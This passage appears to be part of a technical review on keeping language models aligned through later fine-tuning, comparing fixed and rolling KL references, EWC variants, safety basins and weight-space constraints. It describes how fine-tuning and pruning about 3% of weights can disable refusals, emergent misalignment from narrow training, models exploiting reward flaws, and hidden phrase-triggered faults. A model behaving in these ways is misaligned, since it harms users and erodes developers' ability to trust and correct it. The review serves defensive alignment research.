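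On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, the advantage of resetting mostly disappeared. Resets won 17.4% of comparisons and a fixed reference 16.9% with the smallest Qwen model, but the fixed reference was ahead with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (27.6% to 27.1%) and the 3-billion-parameter one (52.8% to 49.2%). In two more runs of the whole procedure at 1.5 billion parameters, each method won once. So resetting is not reliably better even at raising the score. The experiments measured preferences for summaries and answers, which reveal little about whether the models still refused what they had refused before.

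### What a reset makes permanent

The case for a fixed reference is that replacing it with the updated model makes all the drift so far part of the new reference, including useful changes, harmful ones, and any that nobody has noticed. Later models can then stay close to the new reference while being far from the model that passed the original tests.

Replacing the reference also makes damage harder to repair. Suppose an update has lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 90%. If the original model is still the reference, the reverse KL is 0.144 nats, and restoring the refusals brings it back to zero, so the penalty encourages the repair. If the developer first makes the updated model the reference, the reverse KL is zero at 90% and rises to 0.071 nats at 99%, so the penalty weakly discourages the repair.

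Developers are most tempted to reset the reference when the KL is large and the penalty is holding back the score. This is also when a model has moved furthest from its tested behaviour or has begun to exploit a flaw in the reward. A high KL can reflect either a new skill or a new fault, so developers need other evidence to decide whether to reset.

### One EWC penalty or several

Continual learning researchers faced a similar choice when they extended EWC beyond two tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that a third task would require keeping the weights close to those learned for both earlier tasks, with either two penalties or one combined penalty. In the usual reading, each past task gets its own penalty, centred on the weights at the end of training on that task.

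Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, argued that this is a mistake. Applying Bayes' rule again after each task leads to a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all past tasks added together:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + ½ · Σᵢ ( Σₜ λₜ Fₜ,ᵢ ) · (θᵢ − θ_latest,ᵢ)²

The latest weights are already a compromise between the first task and later ones, because an earlier penalty kept them near the first task's weights. Adding another penalty around the first task's weights counts that task's data twice.

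An example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the loss on the alignment data is lowest at a weight of 0, the loss on every later task is lowest at a weight of 1, all the losses have the same curvature, and the penalty strength is 1.

| Later tasks | Training on all data at once | One combined penalty | One penalty per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
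| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The combined penalty gives exactly the same result as training on all the data together. Its centre moves with each task, like a rolling reference, but the penalty also gets stronger, so it keeps the old information. Separate penalties hold the weight at 0.5 no matter how many tasks arrive.

Huszár calls this an unwanted bias toward tasks learned early, and adds that tuning each task's λ could partly hide it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended the penalty in a 2018 letter, *Reply to Huszár: The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. Separate penalties remained in use; *Three types of incremental learning*, a later comparison of methods, defines EWC with one penalty for each past task.

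Huszár seems right about the mathematics, but he wanted to treat all tasks fairly, while a developer who wants to preserve alignment wants it to count for more than any later task. Since alignment came first, a bias toward early tasks is roughly what that developer wants. Choosing the size of the bias would still be better than getting it from double counting. In the example, giving the alignment data a strength of 9 under the combined penalty also keeps the weight at 0.5 after nine tasks. But after 90 tasks the weight would reach 0.91, so a developer who expects many updates and uses the combined penalty has to keep raising that strength.

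Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, went further in the other direction. Their online EWC keeps a single penalty centred on the latest weights and fades the old Fisher values by a factor γ below 1 after each task:

F*_new = γ · F*_old + F_task

This method uses the same amount of memory for any number of tasks. It makes room for new learning in a network of limited size by gradually fading old Fisher values, which is called graceful forgetting. With γ = 0.9, the alignment data's Fisher values keep 39% of their original size after nine updates, and the weight in the example reaches 0.94. A developer could exempt the alignment data from the fading, but the formula does not do so by default.

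Schwarz and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of moving the centre that doesn't appear in the one-weight example. In a real network, the loss is not exactly quadratic, and the Fisher values describe the network as it was when it learned each task. Once the weights have moved, those values are out of date, and no penalty holds the weights near the ones that worked for the old task, so the network forgets older tasks more. Recomputing every old Fisher matrix at the new weights would be more accurate, but it would take too much computation and require the old data. Schwarz and colleagues tested their methods on handwritten alphabets, Atari games and mazes. The closest thing to an alignment test is the EWC baseline in the SafeAnchor experiments, which gave disappointing results.

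### When the intended behaviour changes

A fixed reference can also become wrong when its developers change their minds. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) puts five values at the centre and retires much of the detailed guidance on style. A model that followed the old guidance would be a poor reference for the behaviour that the retired parts covered, even if it had passed every test at the time.

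The penalty would then resist the correction. If the old reference gives the newly preferred kind of response 1% of the time and the developers want it 99% of the time, the reverse KL on those prompts is 4.5 nats, about 30 times the KL for a drop in the refusal rate from 99% to 90%. A developer who lowers β to allow the new responses also weakens the protection of every other behavior.

A narrow exception is safer. The developer can leave the affected prompts out of the penalty, train on the new guidance, keep the penalty on all other alignment prompts, and make the resulting model the new reference once it has passed a full set of tests. Because this reset follows from a decision about what the model should do, rather than a need to rescue a stalled run, the developer can say in advance which changes to expect and count any large change on other prompts as drift.

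A version of EWC in Huszár's paper suits this well. It keeps a separate penalty for each dataset but corrects the centres so that nothing counts twice. In the one-weight example, the corrected centre for the first new task is 1, that task's own optimum, instead of the compromise of 0.5 where training stopped. A developer can therefore drop the penalty for an outdated dataset and train on its replacement as if for the first time. Separate penalties for refusals, honesty and style would let a developer change the style while preserving the other two, to the extent that the quadratic approximation separates them.

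### Slowly averaged references

A compromise between keeping the reference fixed and fully replacing it is to let it follow the model slowly. After each step, the trainer moves the reference a small fraction a of the way toward the current weights. This smooths out sudden changes and limits how fast the model drifts, but not how far it drifts in total. If the model moves steadily in one direction, its distance from the reference levels off at (1 − a)/a steps' worth of movement, or 99 steps' worth for a = 0.01. The penalty then stays constant while both keep moving.

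Several methods from 2023 and 2024 used averaging or frequent replacement in preference training. TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference during DPO training, either by blending in the current model or by replacing the reference. In summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, TR-DPO's results differed from ordinary DPO's by at most two percentage points in either direction. They suspect that resets help mainly when there is a learned reward model to exploit, and DPO has none.

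*Elastic Reset*, by Noukhovitch and colleagues, instead resets the model at regular intervals. It replaces the current model with a running average of its recent weights, then restarts that average from the original model. The original therefore re-enters the average at each reset, which doesn't happen with a simple moving average. *WARP*, by Ramé and colleagues (2024), uses a moving average as the KL reference, merges several separately trained models, and then moves the merged weights part of the way back toward the starting point. Both methods include a return toward the original, which is probably the more valuable part for alignment.

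The moving-average teachers used in self-distillation are closely related to these methods. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, safety collapsed with one such teacher, which shows how quickly a reference updated from its own student can degrade. However, that experiment did not test whether safety survives an unrelated update.

### Two references at once

A developer can also penalize distance from both the original model and the latest one:

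J(π) = average reward − β₁ · KL(π‖π_original) − β₂ · KL(π‖π_previous)

Both penalties contain the logarithm of π, so they combine into a single penalty of strength β₁ + β₂ toward a weighted geometric mean of the two references. With a = β₁/(β₁ + β₂), the optimum is

π* ∝ π_original^a · π_previous^(1−a) · exp( r/(β₁ + β₂) )

If every cycle has the same reward r, the sequence of models converges to π_original · exp(r/β₁), normalized. This is also the optimum for a fixed reference with strength β₁ and no penalty toward the previous model. Therefore, only the penalty toward the original model limits how far the models can drift, while the penalty toward the previous model slows the drift.

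In the earlier example, a rolling reference let a bad response rise from 1% to 60% in five cycles when the reward favoured it by one nat per cycle. If the developer splits the same total strength equally between a fixed reference and a rolling one, the response reaches 6.6% after five cycles and never exceeds 6.9%. The same limit applies to useful behaviour, so the trade-off remains. But this design prevents sudden changes from one release to the next and, unlike a fixed reference alone, lets the model keep some earlier learning that the current reward no longer covers.

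*Progress & Compress* uses two networks. The first learns the new task without a penalty. The method then trains the second, permanent network to match the first one's outputs, while online EWC keeps its weights near their previous values. The first network can therefore change as much as the task requires, but the permanent one learns only what it can under the penalty. For an aligned language model, this would mean training a disposable copy and then transferring its skill into the aligned model.

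*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* uses a related arrangement, a pair of frozen teachers, for which there is some safety evidence. Each teacher has its own prompts, so the method avoids averaging two models that disagree. But someone has to decide in advance which prompts go to which teacher, and a prompt that is both a coding task and a harmful request doesn't clearly belong to either group.

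### Resets that depend on tests

A more cautious policy keeps the reference fixed by default and replaces it only after the candidate replacement passes tests against the original reference. In NVIDIA's recipe, falling scores on capability tests were a reason to reset the reference, but a falling alignment score has to block the reset, because later updates would otherwise be regularized toward a less aligned model.

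If each reset allows the candidate's refusal rate to fall up to two points below the last reference's, ten resets may lower it by 20 points. Measuring the drop from the original model instead limits the total to two points. The original therefore has to remain available for comparison even after it stops being the reference in training. Kaplan's calibration results also favour comparing candidates with the original.

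Composer's regression tests and SafeAnchor's test-and-repair step are both parts of such a gate. But SafeAnchor uses the repaired model as its next reference even if it doesn't fully match the original, and its losses of about two points per domain were each small enough to pass a lenient check.

Trying many candidates also makes the gate less reliable. Suppose a candidate passes if it answers at most four of 200 harmful requests. A model that would answer 5% of such requests passes only 2.6% of the time. But if a team tests 20 equally bad candidates, each on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%. If the team instead tests them all on the same 200 requests, it may choose a candidate that just happens to do well on those. One remedy is to choose the candidate with one set of prompts and decide on the reset with a separate set.

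## Whether closeness in weights preserves values

L2-SP and EWC both rest on the idea that a model keeps its values if its weights stay near an aligned checkpoint. "Near" could mean a small total distance, and L2-SP penalizes weights for moving away from the checkpoint. It could also mean little movement in the directions that affect aligned behaviour most, which EWC is designed to limit. Or it could mean staying inside a region where behaviour hardly changes, however far the model moves within it. Total distance is a poor guide to whether values are preserved, and the other two definitions are useful only to a developer who knows which directions affect aligned behaviour most.

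### Safety basins

The best evidence for a stable region comes from adding random noise to a model's weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four chat models of seven or eight billion weights. They scaled the noise to each layer, so that a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its norm, and measured attack success on 80 harmful requests. Attack success barely changed near the original model, in a region they call a safety basin, then jumped almost like a step function further out.

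The VISAGE score that Bach and colleagues use to measure robustness to such noise comes from this work. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73.3. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned both on ten harmful examples, attack success was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Llama 2 held up only slightly better, so its higher score was of little practical use. Mixing in safe examples helped far more. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, attack success was 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

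Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety intact as long as the model stays in the basin. This is close to true by definition. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a way to keep updates inside the basin, defines it as the set of changes along random directions that keep a harmfulness measure below a threshold. A developer needs to know how far an update can go before it leaves the basin, and measurements with random noise can show this only if training moves the weights in a similar way. The same caveat applies when VISAGE is used to test repaired models, as in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025).

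Part of the flatness also comes from how the experiments measure safety. Peng and colleagues had the models always output the most likely next token. If the first token decides whether a model refuses, a model that gives refusal a 99% probability and one that gives it 51% will both refuse, although the second would answer almost half the time if it sampled its responses.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, confirm that the landscape is smooth when they measure probabilities instead of passes and failures, but argue that the basin is more than a rounding effect. When they added noise to a Qwen model and asked it for a plan to hack a government database, the wording of its answers changed but every noisy copy refused.

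The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. An early Mistral model had a VISAGE score of 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. The weights were identical, so a developer can't judge from closeness in weights how safe the model will be once a customer changes the prompt.

### Distance and direction

Chen and colleagues searched for the direction in weight space that damaged the model fastest and found that even a very short step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning usually falls between this worst case and random noise.

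They also derive a guarantee that holds for any direction. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ in every weight. If the noisy model refuses a share p of harmful requests before an update, and the update moves the weights by a distance d, the share it refuses afterwards is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found that p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. An update of length 0.003 therefore leaves a refusal rate of at least 61%, but at 0.01 the guarantee has fallen to 2%. The noise itself, spread over about 7.6 billion weights, has a total length of about 260. So the model tolerates a random change some 26,000 times longer than the change at which the guarantee runs out.

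Real updates to this model lie well outside the guaranteed range:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples, very low learning rate | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Official maths version | 1,821 |

The long-context version is about 2,000 times further away than the model trained on harmful examples. Yet refusals held up about as well along the long-context direction as under random noise, while along the harmful direction they collapsed quickly and other abilities survived. To guarantee safety, an L2-SP penalty would have to keep the model within a distance of about 0.01, a twenty-fifth of how far the gentlest general-instruction run moved it. Chen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case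 bound and that ordinary fine-tuning can go much further. That is true, but when it does, the model stays safe because of the direction of the update.

A developer may be able to make the basin larger. It grows with model size, and is nearly twice as wide in Qwen2.5-32B as in the 7B model. Chen and colleagues also pretrained a small model (127 million parameters) while adding noise to its weights at every step. They then fine-tuned it on web text and compared it with a normally trained model whose weights had moved equally far. The loss on the original data rose from 3.11 to 6.69 with the noise and from 3.05 to 8.53 without it. This is promising, but the experiment used a small model and measured text prediction, not refusals.

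### Sparse weights that control refusals

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusals depend on most. They scored each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much setting it to zero would change the loss L. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

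In the Llama 2 chat models, these weights made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90% and only mildly reduced accuracy on six general tasks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which later summarized this work, reports that removing a random 3% has a negligible effect.

If the selected 3% of weights are of typical size, setting them to zero moves the model by about 17% of the length of its full weight vector (the square root of 0.03), which an L2-SP penalty would strongly resist. The result therefore shows that two changes of similar size can have very different effects on refusals, but not that a small total distance is unsafe.

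Wei and colleagues froze the critical weights and found that this protected the model only against minor changes. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. This is also a problem for EWC, because it leaves weights with low Fisher values nearly free to change, and fine-tuning can use them to form such a pathway.

Training can also damage alignment without targeting refusals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. In most cases, answers to unrelated questions became more misaligned as the training loss fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried taught the bad advice equally well while causing much less broad misalignment. Even training on the most upvoted answers from an online chemistry forum caused some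 misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

LoRA limits how many parameters training can adjust but not how far the weights move, so these experiments don't establish that a very small weight change is enough to cause misalignment. But earlier work cited by Kaczér and colleagues suggests that general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than misalignment on one topic. If so, a penalty on the total distance the weights move would favour general misalignment over the narrower kind.

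Chen and colleagues offer a geometric account of the same phenomenon. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradients from matching sets of insecure and secure code examples. General knowledge survived about equally well in both directions, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure one. This fits the idea that a model can leave its safety basin while keeping its abilities. But they measured responses to harmful requests, not the bad answers to innocent questions that make emergent misalignment puzzling.

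### How training could bend toward sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose a reason why a harmless update may affect refusals, even if refusals depend on relatively few directions among billions and one would expect the update to miss them.

They begin with a set of alignment prompts and an ideal distribution of responses to each. A model's utility u is the average log-probability it gives to those ideal responses. They then assume that the reference model already responds exactly as it should. Averaging over the ideal responses is now the same as averaging over the reference's own, so the utility lost in an update is

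u(θ_ref) − u(θ) = E[ log p_ref − log p_θ ] = KL(p_ref‖p_θ)

Alignment loss is therefore the forward KL divergence on the alignment prompts. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, the same Fisher approximation that justifies EWC.

The next step is to suppose that F has only a few large eigenvalues, so that alignment is sensitive to changes in just d of the n possible directions. For an update of length η in a random direction, the expected loss is

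η² · Tr(F) / (2n)

where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. On average, only d/n of the update's squared length lies in the sensitive directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in eight million. A random update would then be almost harmless, which is consistent with the safety basins.

Training follows a gradient, however, and the gradient changes along the way. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the reference and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

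θ(t) − θ_ref = −t·g + (t²/2)·H·g + …

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, H·g may have one.

For example, take a harmless weight x and a sensitive weight s, both starting at 0, and let the new task's loss be −x − c·x·s. At the start, changing s has no effect on the loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss, and training begins to move s too. Early in training, x is about t and s is about c·t²/2. If the Fisher information of s is F, the alignment loss is

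½ · F · s² = F · c² · t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. A check after the first few steps would find almost nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues' general result requires three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, the first gradient must nearly avoid those directions, and H·g must have a Fisher-weighted component of at least γ in them. When all three hold, movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and alignment loss grows with the fourth power. They think this explains why refusals can seem stable for a while and then fail rapidly.

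### Problems with the theory and its tests

The result depends mostly on the condition on H·g. This condition assumes that training on the new task bends toward the sensitive directions, which is what needed explaining. Springer and colleagues call the necessary curvature calculation computationally prohibitive, and their experiments do not estimate γ. The loss of alignment is inevitable only if γ is large enough, though they describe it as inevitable.

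The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (100 times as large at t = 0.01), so the lower bound can be negative in the early period it is supposed to describe.

This may be repairable. KL divergence can't be negative, so if the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions perfectly and leaves the outputs unchanged to first order, the t³ term has to vanish. But the remaining t⁴ terms could still cancel one another, and the proof would need to rule that out.

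The theorem also concerns training without a penalty. In the two-weight example, an EWC penalty would add a pull of λ·F·s back toward zero, which balances the task's pull when s reaches c·x/(λF). Removing the s component from every gradient would keep s at exactly zero. Springer and colleagues argue that such filters fail because the sensitive directions rotate during training. This is plausible, but their main theorem assumes those directions stay fixed. The theorem is a good argument against relying on a single check at the start, but it doesn't show that a penalty or filter applied throughout training must fail. Filtering gradients accounted for most of SafeAnchor's benefit.

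Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. They first estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe responses, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a matrix estimated from one gradient per response can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model.

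They then measured how strongly each fine-tuning update overlapped with the sensitive directions. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the trained models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Llama, which scored 1.11 before fine-tuning:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
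| General instructions chosen for their effect on safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, overlap was higher for most of the damaging datasets than for the harmless ones. The exception was the specially chosen general instructions, which made Llama much more harmful although their overlap was ordinary. With LoRA, overlap didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed on the original model misses. They may be right, but many developers fine-tune with LoRA, so for now the overlap score is not a dependable warning of harm. Neither test shows whether harm grows with the fourth power of training time.

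### Whether safety has its own subspace

The theory requires alignment to be sensitive to a few directions. Many defences also require that some directions matter for safety and little else, so that protecting them does not reduce performance elsewhere. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find them.

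One study subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights most. It then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the update that lay along those directions. This gave better maths results after maths training, and more harmful responses after harmful training, than keeping the same share of the update along random directions. Any training seems to be especially effective along the alignment directions.

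In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. When they compared the main directions of different updates, the maths update in the aligned models overlapped more with the harmful update than the alignment update did. They also found no separate region for harmful prompts in the models' internal activations.

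This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who disabled refusals with only a mild loss of general ability, but the two groups searched in different ways. Wei and colleagues measured each weight's effect on refusals and excluded the weights that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions of change without excluding those that general abilities also use. They have good evidence that this common way of finding a safety subspace fails, but weaker evidence that every other way would.

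A penalty may not need a separate subspace. RefusalGuard's directions influence whether a model refuses, and protecting them can preserve refusals even if other abilities also depend on them. The overlap would then hinder new learning.

Some of the disagreement may result from the choice of coordinates. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that safety looks scattered across a model's weights because researchers examine them one at a time. Suppose that harmful prompts always send a layer the input (1, 1), so that its output on them is w₁ + w₂. A developer who can freeze only individual weights has to freeze both to protect this output. If the coordinates are instead the sum and difference of the weights, the developer can freeze just the sum and let training change the difference freely.

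Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole layers:

1. It records the inputs to each layer while the model processes harmful prompts and refusals.
2. It finds the main directions of those inputs and rotates the weight matrix to match them.
3. It measures how strongly each rotated coefficient affects the loss on safety examples.
4. It freezes the most important coefficients and trains the others on the new task.

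They tested this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). On their safety score, where lower is safer, ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.8. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights lowered the score to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. Freezing only 10% of the rotated coefficients gave 14.7.

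The choice of coordinates therefore matters a great deal, at least when a method protects coefficients individually. Rotating the coordinates would make no difference to L2-SP, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. It could help EWC, whose diagonal Fisher matrix ignores correlations between weights, but Kim and colleagues freeze coefficients instead of penalizing them. Their result also doesn't refute Ponkshe and colleagues, because the rotation gathers what the model uses on harmful prompts, and other tasks may use the same coefficients.

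### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, argue that limits on weights alone or activations alone are bound to leave a gap. Consider a layer with weights W and input h. Ignoring the factor from its activation function, a small change in its output is approximately

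Δy ≈ W·Δh + ΔW·h

Keeping ΔW small doesn't prevent the output from changing through Δh. If a method instead keeps Δh small on a set of reference prompts, the output can still change through ΔW, especially on prompts outside that set.

For a fixed prompt, a layer's input changes only if the weights of earlier layers have changed, so a penalty on all the weights also limits the change in that input, Δh. This weakens the argument about weights, though it still applies to methods that constrain only some layers. Small changes can also compound with depth. If each of 32 layers amplifies a signal by an extra 2%, the signal ends up 88% larger.

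The argument about activations is more convincing. Suppose a harmful reference prompt gives the input (1, 0) and an update adds (0, 5) to the weights. The output on that prompt doesn't change, but on a new prompt with the input (1, 0.2) it changes by 1. The developer would see a perfect match on the reference prompts and miss the change on the new one.

Their method, CWAC, combines two constraints. The first restricts weight updates to directions that have almost no effect on a layer's output for a collection of harmful prompts. The weights can still move a long way in those directions, so this constraint does not limit distance. The second constraint penalizes changes in internal features related to refusal. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a larger set of mostly inactive features. They trained it on about 100 million tokens,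 30% from ordinary web text and the rest from harmful prompts that the aligned model had refused.

In the reported experiments, CWAC had the lowest harmfulness scores of the methods compared, across four models and several fine-tuning tasks, and lost little task accuracy. But both constraints depend on a collection of harmful prompts, so they could miss new kinds of harmful requests.

### Values beyond refusal

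Most of this evidence comes from one narrow kind of test, since the papers on basins, sparse weights, curvature and subspaces all use AdvBench's blatantly harmful instructions. Peng, Chen and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, count a response as a refusal if it contains typical refusal phrases. This method can mismeasure even refusal. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, appeared partly safe because it repeated its system prompt and the phrase detector counted the repetition as a refusal.

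In Springer and colleagues' theory, each "skill", such as factual correctness or medical accuracy, has its own prompts, ideal responses and sensitive directions. Protecting the directions for refusal therefore protects medical honesty only to the extent that the two sets of directions overlap. Measuring these directions also requires examples of ideal behaviour, which a developer can collect for harmful requests but not for every situation that values are meant to cover.

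Zhang and colleagues tested more broadly, with 24 questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, 320 about harmful behaviour and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. The damage varied by question, and average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Developers might use such predictions to choose which questions to test, but at least half of the variation would remain unpredicted.

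### Faults in the reference model

Even a perfect method of staying close to the reference would preserve its faults. Springer and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the reference is ideal. Without that assumption, if μ is the ideal distribution of responses, the utility lost in an update is

KL(μ‖p_θ) − KL(μ‖p_ref)

An update can improve the model and still increase its KL divergence from the reference, so a KL penalty discourages the improvement as if it were damage. The same penalty hinders repairs after a reset to a damaged model. Springer and colleagues relax their assumption in an appendix, but the relaxed version still requires that no small change to the reference would improve it much.

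Real references are not like that. When Peng, Chen and colleagues removed the system prompt from a Vicuna model, they found that the original weights were a local peak of attack success, and slightly altered copies refused more often. They also tried six jailbreak prompts that other researchers had designed against Llama 2. Four of them worked on the original model, but some small random changes to its weights made the attacks much less successful. Holding a model exactly at its reference would keep both weaknesses. (Random noise is not much of a defence, because an attacker can design prompts that work on the altered copies too.)

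A fault that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to deal with. Suppose the reference gives dangerous advice 90% of the time when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and its developers have never tested that phrase. If no training prompt contains it either, nothing in the objective rewards removing the behaviour, and a weight penalty discourages changes that might have removed it by accident. If the prompts used for a KL penalty include the phrase, the penalty directly discourages removing the fault. Reducing the dangerous advice from 90% to 1% would add 2.2 nats of reverse KL on those prompts, about 15 times as much as letting refusals fall from 99% to 90%.

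A more robust reference could make this worse. Chen and colleagues propose training with noise to protect whatever the model has already learned. If that includes a hidden fault, the fault may also be harder to remove with later training.

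## What the penalties cost in new learning

A penalty that keeps a model near its reference also limits what the model can learn from new data. A strong enough penalty preserves all of the model's existing behavior but prevents it from learning anything new, so a developer can't judge a penalty only by how well it preserves refusals.

### Comparing methods along a trade-off curve

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes two extremes, in which a developer either maximizes new learning by training more parameters for more steps at a higher learning rate, or minimizes forgetting by not training the model. Each setting of a method gives a result between these extremes. Plotting new learning against retained behaviour for many settings gives the method's trade-off curve. One method beats another if it retains more for any given amount of learning.

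A sweep by Kaczér and colleagues shows that comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either subtly bad answers about law or insecure code, using five KL penalty strengths. Bad answers to general questions count as failures, but those within the trained subject count as successful learning because the model was trained to give them. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

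| KL strength | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

They used 0.1 in their main experiments. On the code data, someone who saw only that row would conclude that the penalty halves new learning, although 0.03 suppresses broad misalignment almost as well at hardly any cost. On the legal data, no strength achieves both aims. (In the main experiment, the same 0.1 penalty on the legal data gave 2.2% instead of 3.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or so mean little.)

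LDIFS, the penalty on internal activations, barely helped. With the legal data, misalignment on general questions stayed between 25% and 27% at every strength from 0.01 to 1.0. But misalignment on legal questions hardly changed either, so the penalty was probably too weak to have any effect. The sweep doesn't rule out a useful trade-off at strengths of 10 or 100.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best results without a penalty, by mixing in 5% harmless conversations, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. On the legal data, 0.8% of the resulting model's answers to general questions and 21.7% of its answers to legal ones were misaligned, a result no KL strength came near. But 15.0% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% under KL at 0.1. Azarbal and colleagues had found KL better than mixing, but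 they measured it on alignment examples. In Kaczér's experiments, the penalty applied to the bad answers, so it opposed what the model was supposed to learn.

A method can have a better curve because it moves the model less to learn the task. In the digit experiments of *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rose with KL in the same way for every method, so the methods with better curves were those that reached a given accuracy with less KL.

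### Refusals after one update in *Unforgotten Safety*

Alssum and colleagues compared two reference penalties with replay, which reuses stored safety examples during the update. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and the rest harmless requests that looked harmful. They then gave the model one LoRA update on maths problems, film reviews or Python code. The table shows attack success, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and accuracy on the new task, both in percent.

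| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: accuracy | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: accuracy | Code: attacks | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Learning without Forgetting applies the hidden-state penalty to the user's own prompts. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the aligned model's raw output scores on them, then penalizes the squared change in those scores. So DER also penalizes drift from the reference model, but measures it on safety prompts. It needed only about 5% as many safety prompts as new examples.

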